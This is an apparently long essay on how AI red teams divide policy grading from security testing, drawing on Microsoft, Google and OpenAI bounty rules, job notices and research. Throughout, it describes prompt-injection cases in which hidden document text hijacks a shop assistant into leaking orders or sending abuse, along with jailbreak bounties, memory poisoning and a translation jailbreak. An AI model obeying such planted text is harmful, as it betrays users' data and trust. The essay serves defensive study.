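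The collaboration was already under way when Microsoft prepared its Bing chatbot. In a 2023 post, Microsoft described how dozens of security and responsible AI experts spent hundreds of hours attacking the product before its release. They tested the entire search service as well as the model behind it, and considered ordinary users as well as malicious ones. Microsoft argued that looking for both kinds of risk gives a "single snapshot" of how attacks and even harmless use can compromise a system. Of the reasons for joint testing, this one best fits case A, because when two teams produce separate lists of problems, someone else has to decide whether to fix the worst slur or the worst leak first. But the joint exercise was not the only testing, since responsible AI experts had already red-teamed GPT-4, the underlying model, and Bing's developers had done their usual software security work.

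Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Most were applications, plugins and assistants built around a model, and the rest were models alone. This mix suits a joint team because content and security problems can overlap in more places in an application than in a bare model. Microsoft summarises the paper's five case studies as covering traditional security, responsible AI and psychosocial harms.

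In the security case, an AI product for processing video used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Without tricking the model, an attacker could have uploaded a specially made file that caused the server to send requests to internal systems that outsiders cannot reach. Somebody who tested only the model would have missed this, and so would any policy grader, since no output was objectionable. The usual fix is to update the library.

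In one responsible AI case, the team examined how a chatbot responds to a user in distress. The user means no harm, and the risk is to their own mental health. In another, testers asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying gender, and checked the results for stereotypes. Neither problem has an obvious equivalent of a software fix such as updating FFmpeg. A hacker could run both tests competently and still not know whether a particular reply would comfort a grieving person or make things worse.

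Bullwinkel and colleagues use PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool for automated attacks, but they insist that people must still decide which risks to pursue and judge how users might interpret a reply. A language model can judge fairly well whether a text contains hate speech or explicit sexual content. It is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, cybersecurity and chemical or biological weapons, and in several operations the team relied on subject experts to assess material that neither its own members nor a model could evaluate. Since cybersecurity is one of these fields, security findings can also need an outside expert.

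The team has grown since then and needs more outside help. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) reports more than 100 operations in 2025, which the company calls a 1.5-fold increase on the previous year. Over the past year, Microsoft has also worked with ten outside firms with general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In July 2026 it announced a further network of outside specialists and grants to 18 university laboratories. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, many of the most dangerous failures require knowledge of a field, language or region that "no single internal team can fully replicate".

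Microsoft's transparency report gives two examples of expertise that the red team deepened during the year, both in security. One is memory poisoning, in which an attacker makes a system remember false information, and the other is detecting backdoors in models whose internals anyone can download. The report mentions psychosocial risks mainly in connection with conversational products and with "systematic measurement", a separate, centrally managed programme of repeated tests. This pattern may reflect only the choice of examples, but one would expect it if security work were gradually taking over a joint team. The published figures don't show how the 100 operations were divided between security and psychosocial risks.

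Microsoft may not have a single team either. *What is AI red teaming?*, a Microsoft training page, refers to "several AI Red Teams" that test the models and applications the company uses. The teams evidently share an approach, since the page describes looking for both security and responsible AI failures, but the company may have found that one group could not do all the work.

### Sharing the attacks but not the rulings

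A defender of separate judgement can grant most of this and still argue that testers who attack together should not necessarily judge the findings together. None of the writers above makes this reply explicitly, but the practice at Microsoft, the leading example of a joint team, supports part of it. When Ray described the process in 2024, the AI Red Team sent each issue it found to a Responsible AI Measurement Team, which evaluated how much of a threat it was, so other people did at least some of the rating. Ray does not say who decided what kind of failure each issue was.

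Supporters of a joint team can reply that the person who ran an attack knows things that a later reader does not. In case B, the tester who wrote the hidden text knows immediately that the assistant obeyed it, but a colleague could not tell this from the email alone. Handing findings over therefore loses information, though the tester could reduce the loss by attaching the supplier's document and a log of what the assistant did. This is a reason to keep good records and a strong reason to hear the tester's view, but it is not a reason to let the tester decide whether a reply to a grieving customer was cruel.

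Sinha and colleagues' advice to consult psychologists is already a step towards separate rulings, because a psychologist who reads a transcript and calls the reply dangerous has done much of the judging. Sinha and colleagues do not say whether her opinion binds the team. If she thinks the reply could lead someone to hurt themselves, and the head of the team, a former hacker, thinks it was merely clumsy, one of them has to make the final decision.

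## The case for joint testing with separate rulings

On this third view, anyone may look for failures by any method, but each finding gets one ruling under the content policy and another under the security rules, made by different people if the organisation has enough staff. The psychologist can rule on whether the reply was dangerous to the customer, the former hacker can rule on whether anyone crossed a security boundary, and the record can keep both answers, so the two do not have to settle their disagreement by rank.

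In case C, where a supplier's hidden text triggered an abusive email, the testers would write up one finding and attach the document, the email and a log. A policy grader would rule on the abuse and a security tester on the hijacking. An organisation with only one tester could still have that person answer the two questions separately. That might be enough to stop the courteous wording in case B from hiding the leak.

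Few authors argue explicitly for this arrangement. The clearest working examples are the rules companies publish for outside reports, especially for bug bounties. A company can't tell outsiders which failures to find, so it has to sort whatever they send, and it publishes its criteria because people who report failures want to know which ones earn a reward. These rules don't show how a company organises its own testers. Microsoft has a joint AI red team and Google has separate ones, yet both treat an outsider's report of offensive text differently from a report of stolen data.

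Other companies draw a similar line. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products and found 48 that explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Companies accepted reports about access to data in all nine cases where they mentioned it, but only three accepted jailbreaks, which came up eleven times.

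Piao and colleagues give a rationale for judging by outcome: if a command leaks sensitive data, the company should pay to fix the leak whether the attacker exploited a database or a language model. They add that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct the grammar of abusive writing. On this view, AI has raised people's expectations about harmful content without changing what a vulnerability is. They also give the opposing view, that AI needs its own disclosure rules, partly because developers can't patch a model the way they patch ordinary software.

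### Microsoft's two sets of criteria

Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems* lists security vulnerabilities and content problems separately. The first of its two families of security vulnerabilities, "inference manipulation", covers attacks that change a model's response to a particular request without changing the model, such as prompt injection or altering an image so that the model misreads it. Microsoft rates these attacks by what the attacker gains. An attack that can steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, is Critical if it works without the user doing anything, and Important, one grade lower, if the user has to click on something.

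The other family, "inferential information disclosure", covers attacks that use a model's answers to work out its training data, its internal design or what other people typed into it. The rating depends on how confidential the information is. For example, reconstructing training records is rated Important if they are confidential and Low if they are public. Extracting a service's system prompt does not count as a vulnerability.

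The content part's eleven categories cover weapons of mass destruction, false information, elections, sexual content, hate speech, self-harm, incitement to violence, offensive language, unfair treatment, help with malicious activities, and child sexual abuse material, which reporters must send elsewhere. Microsoft decides only whether a problem is in scope for investigation, and "at this stage" gives it no severity rating. To decide, it considers how detailed the response was, whether the information was already available, and how the user was interacting with the system.

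Microsoft has therefore developed its security criteria much further than its content criteria. Engineers can use the security ratings to decide which leak to fix first. But a reply that encourages suicide and one that contains a swear word may both be marked "in scope" under the content criteria, so somebody still has to rank them by other means.

In a 2024 post, Microsoft wrote that jailbreaks "should not have an incident severity of their own", because the severity should depend on what happens as a result. Microsoft considers harmful text that only one user sees an isolated and limited incident. The incident is more severe if the system takes automated actions or shows the text to other people. This approach helps testers avoid confusing cleverness with severity, since the effort put into a jailbreak doesn't affect its rating. It works badly for self-harm, though, because the one user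 who sees the text may be the person it endangers.

The same post sorts examples of harm under two headings, and some of its choices are debatable. Microsoft puts generating ransomware under "AI safety and security risks", although a model that writes ransomware for its own user has broken a content policy and may not have crossed any security boundary. It puts attacker control of a loan or hiring system's decisions under "responsible AI risks", although this looks like a security failure. People are likely to argue about such cases when each finding has to go under one heading. Separate rulings on policy and security avoid much of that argument, because a finding can fail both tests.

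Microsoft uses the security criteria to decide which reports it pays for. Under the rules of its *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, a report about the Copilot assistant can earn between $250 and $30,000. Content problems typically earn nothing, and neither does prompt injection that affects only the attacker. But researchers can report content problems through the same portal, by selecting "AI derived harm" in the form's section on security impact. This is close to what the third view recommends, which is to collect all findings through one channel and then judge them by different criteria.

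GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, has a specific security criterion for one of its coding agents. A report should show that the agent reached something outside its assigned repository (the store of project files), or that its changes were added to the project without the required review. A reviewer can check either fact without judging the prompt.

### Google's single reward table

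Google began paying for reports about generative AI in 2023, through an existing programme for abuse of its products. From the start, it accepted reports of prompt injections that victims could not see and that changed their accounts, but excluded reports of jailbreaks in a user's own session.

A year later, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. First, they usually affect only the user's own session, so the harm is hard to assess. Second, it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are duplicates, which matters because Google pays the first person to report a bug. Third, there may be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, so fixing them all may be impossible. Only the first reason concerns how to judge a finding. The other two explain why jailbreaks are awkward for a bug bounty, but they would not stop a policy grader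 from ruling on the output.

*How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced Google's separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says the new programme came with clearer rules on scope and rewards. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google combined the rewards for abuse and security in one table. One panel now reviews the reports and pays the highest reward that either kind of issue allows. An attack that changes a victim's account or data can earn $20,000 in a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini apps, and $15,000 in a standard one. Multipliers can raise the maximum to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

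A researcher who finds a way to misuse a product no longer has to work out whether Google would call it abuse or a security flaw. But the merger of these two categories does not extend to content. SecurityWeek lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope. Read literally, that list would exclude case B, in which a supplier's hidden text leaks an order history. Yet the programme rewards attacks that leak sensitive data without the user's approval. A press report, *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, also describes an indirect prompt injection as an example of the kind of harm that qualifies. In it, a poisoned calendar event could open smart shutters and turn off the lights. Google presumably means to exclude direct injections and any others that change only what the model says.

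In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Google said that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". It wants people to report such issues with the feedback tools inside each product, and to include the model, the context and other metadata. *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reports that Google's safety teams can then "diagnose the model's behavior" and carry out long-term safety training across the whole model.

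A practical argument for this channel is that failures can be hard to reproduce. Google found that even a well-written report with a screen recording was sometimes not enough. Closely related models can respond differently, and staff can't tell whether the report is wrong or the failure happens only "about once every hundred times". A report that records which model was running, and in what context, gives them a better chance of reproducing the failure. Separate channels can therefore collect evidence suited to each ruling, although case C would need both.

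### OpenAI's two programmes

OpenAI has run its Security Bug Bounty since April 2023 and had rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The programme's November 2025 rules exclude jailbreaks, offensive replies and instructions for doing bad things. OpenAI says that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and asks people to report problems with the model's behaviour through a separate form. A content problem can earn a reward only if it also has a security impact that OpenAI can verify directly.

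In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty for issues that pose a real risk of abuse or harm but may not count as security vulnerabilities. The safety and security teams triage the submissions and can move them between the two programmes, depending on scope and who owns the problem. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a summary of a press report, gives the top reward as $7,500.

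OpenAI's new Safety Bug Bounty handles attacks as well as the old programme does, although its name suggests that it handles content. It covers text from a third party that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. It also covers other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to evade suspensions or controls on automated accounts. If a flaw gives users access to data or functions beyond their permissions, OpenAI wants it reported to the older Security Bug Bounty. Both programmes therefore deal mostly with what most security testers would call security problems.

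For hijacked agents, the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time to qualify for payment. This saves reviewers from chasing results they cannot repeat, which was Google's complaint, but it is a poor measure of danger. Suppose an attacker's hidden text works one time in ten, and he plants it in 20 documents that the shop's assistant will read. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The shop should want to know about this attack even though it would not qualify, so the threshold for paying outsiders shouldn't also be used to decide what counts as a vulnerability.

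Jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI specifically excludes those that produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine. It may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix.

OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks in private campaigns. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find a universal jailbreak for ChatGPT agent, a single prompt that would get it to answer all ten questions in a chemical and biological safety challenge. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set a similar challenge that September. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to clear five questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent but kept it private, and doubled the reward to $50,000, more than six times the reported maximum for the public Safety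 Bug Bounty.

The breaches these campaigns pay for are policy breaches, because the user is the attacker and no outsider has to cross a security boundary. The campaigns also address most of Google's objections to rewarding jailbreaks. OpenAI chooses the questions in advance, so it has already decided that the answers would be harmful. The April 2026 campaign reserved its full reward for the first complete success, which limits disputes about duplicates, though OpenAI can make smaller awards for partial successes. Fixing every jailbreak may still be impossible, but OpenAI evidently thinks that finding some of them is worth the money. However, the campaigns test only the harm OpenAI has chosen.

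### One report under three sets of rules

Suppose the shop's assistant were a product of each company in turn, and an outsider reported case C to all three.

Microsoft would classify the hijacking as a prompt injection. If sending email counts as a privileged action on another user's behalf, Microsoft would rate the attack Critical if the assistant reads suppliers' documents automatically, and Important if an employee has to click on one first. It would treat the wording of the email as offensive language and decide only whether to investigate. The reporter could earn a bounty for the hijacking but nothing extra for the insults.

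Google's panel would look for harm to the victim. Infosecurity Magazine lists "rogue actions" among the qualifying attacks, and an email the shop never meant to send is probably one. The abusive wording would go through the product's feedback tool, so the reporter might have to describe the same email twice.

At OpenAI, the report would go to the Safety Bug Bounty as a third-party prompt injection if the hidden text worked at least half the time. If the reviewers found that the attack also opened orders beyond the user's permissions, they could reroute it to the Security Bug Bounty. Neither programme would pay for a report of the rudeness.

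Suppose a customer coaxes the same insults out of the assistant in his own chat. All three companies' normal rules would exclude the report from rewards, because nobody else has seen the text and the assistant has only replied. If the policy bans abuse outright, a policy grader should give the text the same ruling in both cases, so only the security ruling changes. A single score would have to either exaggerate the private insults or understate the hijacking.

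The companies' rules cover the criteria in much more detail than who applies them. Microsoft receives both kinds of report through one portal. Google gives abuse and security reports to one panel and sends content reports to its safety teams. OpenAI refers to Safety and Security Bug Bounty "teams", but Infosecurity Magazine describes one team responsible for both programmes. Piao and colleagues say future research should examine which department receives reports sent to companies' separate AI safety addresses. The rules are therefore good evidence that separate criteria are workable, but much weaker evidence that separate judges are. In 2024 Microsoft had a measurement team assess the red team's findings, which is more direct evidence for separate judges, though from only one company.

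### Reports that earn no reward

If companies pay for reports of leaks but not of slurs, outside researchers have a financial reason to look for leaks. A content report may also get less attention because it has no severity rating or reward to justify the time spent on it. Under separate rulings, policy failures could then be neglected relative to security failures, even though anyone was free to report them.

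Figures from Piao and colleagues give the objection some support. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents they linked to AI companies, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems under their disclosure policies. The comparison probably overstates how much companies neglect these problems. The incident database relies heavily on press reports and public submissions, so it probably records offensive chatbots more often than quietly repaired leaks. Piao and colleagues also could not observe internal testing, which may find many content failures before the public does.

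Researchers also object to the definition of a vulnerability. A TecnetOne blog post describes a dispute over several reports about Copilot. Microsoft concluded that the behaviour had not crossed a security boundary, because it affected only the user's own session and gave no unauthorised access. The researcher considered any manipulation of the AI beyond its intended limits to be a security concern. Under separate rulings, Microsoft can be right that there was no vulnerability and the researcher can still have found a policy breach, though that is little comfort to him if only security rulings lead to action.

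The companies reply that they do want these reports. Microsoft says it welcomes submissions about safety and societal harm, and uses them to develop its standards and guide product discussions. OpenAI argues that reports sent through the proper form allow its researchers to improve the model. In 2024, Google acknowledged that jailbreaks do real harm and said it planned to offer grants to selected researchers to study them. It hoped to learn how to classify their impact and recognise duplicates. These replies are sensible because a bounty suits a flaw that engineers can fix once, while most content problems need a change to the model or the policy.

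The replies lack evidence of results. Google reported that its bounty received more than 140 reports about generative AI in the first year and that about one in six led a product team to make changes. That share was similar to the rate across its reward programmes. The three companies' descriptions of their content channels include no equivalent figures, such as how many reports arrive, how many lead to retraining or how long that takes. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies track content reports through dedicated channels and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm, but they do not ask companies to pay for the reports.

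The third view doesn't require unequal rewards. OpenAI's biological campaigns show that a company can pay well for a policy breach when it considers the harm serious enough. It is harder to tell whether ordinary content reports get a fair hearing. The shop could check its own reports by counting how many of each kind led to a change and measuring how long customers waited for it.

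## Do the two jobs need different skills?

Suppose the shop has one tester, a former hacker, who judges everything from the slur to the leaked order history. Whether the shop should also hire a policy grader depends on what skills policy grading requires and how many of them she could learn in a few weeks. She can probably do some of the grading already, because the two jobs have a few tasks in common.

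### Grading against a policy

A policy grader starts by reading the rule closely. Suppose a shop's AI assistant tells a customer that the courier is an idiot. The shop's policy forbids abuse, but it may not say clearly whether that includes abuse of people outside the conversation. The grader has to work out what the rule covers, apply the same reading when the next reply insults a supplier, and tell whoever wrote the policy if the wording doesn't settle it.

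Consistency is hardest in borderline cases. For *Case as Judge* (2026), 20 senior content moderators graded posts about antagonism between men and women on a four-level scale from safe to high risk. They had to distinguish controversial but restrained opinions from implied hostility, and implied hostility from open hostility. Even with senior moderators, the organisers double-blind checked a tenth of each round's labels to keep the grades consistent, and sent a batch back for regrading unless agreement exceeded 95%.

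Graders also need to know the language and culture of the people who will read the output. A friendly phrase in one dialect can be an insult in another, and a hacker who speaks only English would miss the insult in a Spanish reply. In an undated job notice for its content red team (CART), *Content Adversarial Red Team Analyst, Trust and Safety*, Google preferred applicants who had worked in several languages and understood content moderation policies. Majumdar and colleagues cite research suggesting that most red teamers employed by companies know little about language, culture, history, law or ethics.

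Some rulings have legal consequences. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) describes a job reviewing flagged material from the company's products, work similar to grading test results. The analyst rules on new or ambiguous cases, writes decision trees so that other reviewers reach the same answers, and coordinates Anthropic's legally required reports to outside bodies. Anthropic prefers applicants who know the specialist scales for classifying abuse material.

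A grader needs to know the subject when the danger is technical. *ExpGuard* (2026), which presents a moderation system for specialised fields, notes that people without expertise in the field struggle to label text full of jargon. Several language models labelled its test set, and the experts who checked the labels agreed with them in nearly all cases. So an organisation may sometimes need an expert only to check a model's judgements, although Microsoft's red team found models less reliable in fields such as medicine and weapons.

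Researchers often choose graders without considering any of these qualifications. Eight of the red teamers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) used people to evaluate or inspect results. One hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and others used students or colleagues. The study found no agreed standards for choosing graders.

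### Breaking in and proving it

A security tester starts with the threat model, which for the shop might include a dishonest supplier. The tester then traces what the assistant reads, which tools it can use and whose permissions it has when it uses them. In case B, where hidden text leaks an order history, she would look for a "confused deputy", a program with legitimate permissions that an attacker tricks into using them on his behalf.

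Once the attack works, she has to reproduce it from a clean system, remove the steps that made no difference, and count how often it succeeds, because a model's replies vary. She also has to prove its impact, for example by getting a dummy customer's orders sent to an address she controls. OpenAI's *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products* asks for findings that include the steps to reproduce the flaw, an analysis of how exploitable it is, its impact, and practical advice on fixing it.

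OpenAI wants at least seven years' experience for the security job, including penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) or similar work, and exceptional skill at reading code. A policy grader could not acquire that in a few weeks, nor could a security tester learn Spanish and the law on reporting child abuse in that time.

But these are mostly skills for producing a security finding, and judging one can take much less skill. If the tester attaches the supplier's document, a log of the assistant's actions and the list of who may see the orders, a careful policy grader could confirm that case B crossed a boundary. The grader would have more trouble rating its severity, which depends on how easily somebody could repeat the attack or combine it with another. With content, judging a finding is often harder than producing it. Anyone can type the question that draws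 a bad reply about self-harm, but deciding whether the reply is dangerous may require a clinician.

Automation may change which skills security testers need. OpenAI is hiring an *Offensive Security Agent Engineer* to build AI agents that find vulnerabilities, check that they are exploitable, and help get them fixed. The company wants agents to do most repeatable security testing while people work on the automation and difficult reviews. If that succeeds, human testers will spend less time reproducing exploits and more deciding which ones matter.

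### Skills that both jobs use

Both jobs need people who can imagine how a system will fail. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. It identifies critical thinking as common to military, cybersecurity and disinformation red teaming, whose practitioners think like outsiders and question routine practices. A policy tester who plays a lonely teenager and a security tester who plays a dishonest supplier both think this way. The paper adds that practitioners with experience in other kinds of red teaming often think that testing by prompts alone ignores lessons from those fields.

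Both kinds of evaluator also need to know how models fail. A policy grader who has never seen a model give way after ten polite refusals might stop testing after the third. A security tester needs the same knowledge to write the hidden text. Both have to keep careful records too, because an engineer can't do much with a slur or a leak without knowing which version of the model produced it.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) argues that the work of policy experts and machine-learning practitioners is converging. Companies now give written content rules to language models as instructions, so the people who write the rules have to learn how a model responds to wording, and the engineers have to learn what the rules mean. The paper predicts jobs for "AI policy translators" who can work with both. This makes it easier to imagine one person doing more of the work, but tracing permissions through a company's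 network requires very different knowledge from instructing a model.

### What employers ask for

Job notices show which skills employers consider essential. CART advertised for an *Associate Principal Analyst, Content Adversarial Red Team* (2026) and a *Senior Engineering Analyst, Content Adversarial Red Team* (2026). On the security side, Google sought a *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team, DeepMind* (2026) to attack AI agents. Anthropic advertised for a *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) and a *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026), the latter to enforce its policy on hacking.

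| Job | Main experience required | Advertised US salary | Warning about disturbing content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, content analyst (May) | 7 years in data analytics, Trust and Safety, policy, cybersecurity or a related field | $142,000–$205,000 | Yes |
| Google, content engineering analyst (August) | 5 years of data analysis and 5 of managing projects | $159,000–$230,000 | Yes |
| Google, DeepMind security engineer (July) | 5 years in red teaming, offensive security or attacks on machine learning; has developed exploits for generative models | $174,000–$253,000 | No |
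| Anthropic, child safety analyst (July) | Trust and safety, moderation or policy enforcement involving child safety | $245,000–$285,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic, cyber harm analyst (July) | Cybersecurity, and reviewing content or enforcing policy at volume | $285,000–$330,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic, red team engineer (July) | Penetration testing, red teaming or application security; has jailbroken models | $320,000–$405,000 | No |

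Google is willing to take people from either policy or cybersecurity for CART, which counts against a sharp divide between the jobs. Older notices for the team fit the same pattern. For the *Senior Content Adversarial Red Team Analyst* role, Google preferred a master's degree in computer science, information security or a related field, and an understanding of moderation policies. For the *Engineering Analyst, Content Adversarial Red Team* role, it wanted seven years of programming and six of adversarial testing, jailbreaking or similar work. The minimum requirements in the August 2026 notice include no mention of policy or cybersecurity.

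However, security experience qualifies people for policy testing more often than the reverse. A hacker could apply to join CART, but ten years of enforcing content rules would not meet the minimum requirements for the DeepMind job. Anthropic treats a background in trust and safety as an advantage for its red team engineer, not a requirement. Employers seem to think that a security tester can learn to look for harmful content more easily than a policy grader can learn to break into systems. They may be right about finding harmful content, but a CART analyst also works with policy specialists who can help decide whether it breaks the rules.

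Anthropic's cyber harm analyst is the clearest example of a job that needs both kinds of skill. The analyst makes policy judgements about whether users have broken Anthropic's rules on cyberattacks and malware, but the job requires cybersecurity experience, such as exploit development or malware analysis. The best policy grader for this subject may well be a former security tester. Anthropic lists all three of its jobs in the table under one department, Safeguards, even though they require different skills.

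Each company advertises its highest salaries for security jobs. Security skills may be scarcer, or the companies may value the work more. The jobs also differ in seniority and location, so the salaries don't show that security evaluation is harder. Job advertisements describe the people employers hope to hire, who may differ from the people doing the work. For example, the 17 people interviewed in China for *Organization Matters* (2025) included product managers and engineers who did red teaming as part of other jobs.

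### Pairing specialists

An organisation that can't find one person with all the skills it needs can pair two people. Daniel Fabian, who leads both Google's traditional red team and its AI Red Team, told the news site Help Net Security that few people are skilled at both conventional hacking and model poisoning, but that a hacker can work alongside a specialist in attacks on machine learning. He was explaining why Google had set up the AI team in addition to the traditional one.

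Google still recruits some specialists in a way that fits this approach. For its *Software Engineer, Adversarial ML, Red Team* role (2026), it requires experience of software development and machine learning but only prefers experience of red teaming. Similarly, applicants for OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* role in cybersecurity need depth in either cybersecurity or model evaluation, and enough knowledge of the other to work with specialists in it. The role includes distinguishing mere policy failures from behaviour that creates a serious risk in the real world.

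The combination Fabian described may be less rare now. DeepMind's July notice requires applicants to understand the architecture of language models and to have developed exploits for them. But applicants who meet these requirements may not be able to poison a model's training data, because their exploits could be prompt injections, which take much less knowledge of machine learning to write.

A hacker and a policy grader could also work as a pair, although Fabian was not talking about policy graders. They could judge results together as well as provoke failures. When judging a result, each could explain to the other what the log or the wording meant. The organisation would have to pay for a second person's time, but this need not be a full-time job. A clinician who read difficult transcripts one afternoon a week might be enough.

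### Exposure to disturbing material

Policy evaluators also face emotional demands that are less common in security work. Google warns applicants for CART that they may see graphic or upsetting content, while the security job notices in the table don't include this warning. The division isn't exact, since Anthropic warns its cyber harm analyst too.

Most of the evidence on how such work affects people comes from content moderators. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at one international company, about 80% of those it employed. Of these, 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress and 28.8% had low wellbeing. Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly and monthly group scored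 almost the same as those who saw it less often. Symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, followed the same pattern.

If daily exposure caused the difference, rotation could reduce the total harm, because several people could each see a little without much effect. But the survey can't show that exposure was the cause, because respondents reported how often they saw content they found distressing, and someone who is already unwell may find more of it distressing. The job isn't bad for everyone, since half of the 89 respondents who had moved into moderation from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

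Red teamers face an additional strain because they help create the material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares them to actors who play violent characters. It cites interviews in which red teamers reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and said they felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. It also describes a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people showed signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a learner they knew wasn't real.

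These comparisons are plausible, but nobody has shown how common the problems are among red teamers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of the work. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that participants in an early Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks.

Existing advice tends to favour varied work. Pendse and colleagues recommend giving red teamers different kinds of project, by analogy with advice to vary social workers' caseloads. In Anthropic's study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), the researchers suggested that participants alternate between more and less harmful tasks, and paid them for their time rather than by quota to avoid adding pressure.

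Rotating staff conflicts with specialisation when the hardest material needs the most expertise. A security tester can't fill in for a child safety specialist every other week, because someone without the training would see disturbing images and might also misjudge them. It is better to rotate the specialist's tasks. She could grade transcripts about self-harm on Monday, then spend two days updating guidelines or checking ordinary customer complaints. A joint team might find this easier because it has more kinds of work to offer, but a separate policy team could do it too.

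Some protections don't depend on how an organisation divides the jobs. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* suggests breaks, opt-outs and letting people choose topics they can tolerate. Moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, though not significantly less distress. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) study altering the images that moderators see in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*.

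### Testing both groups on the same transcripts

No published study appears to have given policy graders and security testers the same transcripts and compared their rulings. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises by type of participant: expert red teamers, subject experts, crowdworkers or members of the public. These categories don't separate policy graders from security testers. The paper lists 17 works in which people wrote prompts and only four in which they evaluated results.

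A suitable experiment could use a test copy of the shop's assistant and 120 findings, 30 for each of the four cases. Researchers would recruit 40 policy graders and 40 security testers who had never seen the findings. Every participant would judge whether the output in each finding broke the policy, whether anyone crossed a security boundary, and how severe the failure was. The researchers would know the correct security answers because they had set the permissions and planted the attacks. For the policy answers, they would need the people who wrote the policy to agree on a ruling for each finding beforehand, and they would set aside any finding on which those people couldn't agree.

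Half of each group would see only the conversation and the output. The other half would also get any documents the assistant had read, a log of its actions and the list of permissions. This would help show whether evaluators miss leaks because they lack skill or because they lack information. Suppose graders spotted 20% of the leaks with only the conversation and output and 85% with the full record, while testers spotted 25% and 90%. The record would then matter far more than the evaluator's background, and the shop should improve its logs before hiring anyone.

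The researchers could then train a random half of each group for a day in the other group's job and give everyone a fresh set of findings. If the trained graders caught up with the testers on leaks, and the trained testers caught up with the graders on abuse, one person could probably make both rulings. If a gap remained after the training, that would support using different people. The researchers would have to count false alarms as well as misses, because a tester who called every odd reply a vulnerability would catch all the leaks but also report replies that aren't vulnerabilities, such as the pirate one.

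The experiment would test only how well people judge findings, not how well they provoke them. An organisation could run a smaller version with findings it has already resolved, as long as nobody who worked on them took part.

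## Can testers grade their own findings?

A tester spends two days trying to make a shop's AI assistant abusive. It eventually tells her that her question is "a bit silly", and she records a policy breach. A colleague who reads the exchange the next morning finds the reply slightly rude but decides it isn't a breach. Both are competent, but the failure rate the shop reports will depend on which of them grades the exchange.

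### What the tester wants to see

The tester has reason to overrate the reply, whatever the policy says. She has spent two days on it and would like something to show for them. If the shop pays her for each success, she also earns more by counting a doubtful reply as one. And because she was trying to get an insult, she may see one in a sentence that anyone else would find clumsy.

There is little direct evidence of this bias. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Anthropic's early study, participants rated the success of their own attacks. Other people rated some of the same conversations, and agreement was low. Success was therefore partly a matter of opinion, but the attackers' ratings weren't necessarily the wrong ones. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) excluded participants' ratings of their own prompts from its analysis to avoid self-assessment bias. This precaution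 is easy to take, but it doesn't show how large the bias is.

Academic work on jailbreaks gives a stronger hint, because the people who invent an attack often choose how to grade it. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, complained that most jailbreak papers claimed high success rates, often close to 100%. One paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 by only translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic, and printed the start of what looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result and read the replies in full, most were empty or incoherent, and they contained nothing a bomb-maker could use.

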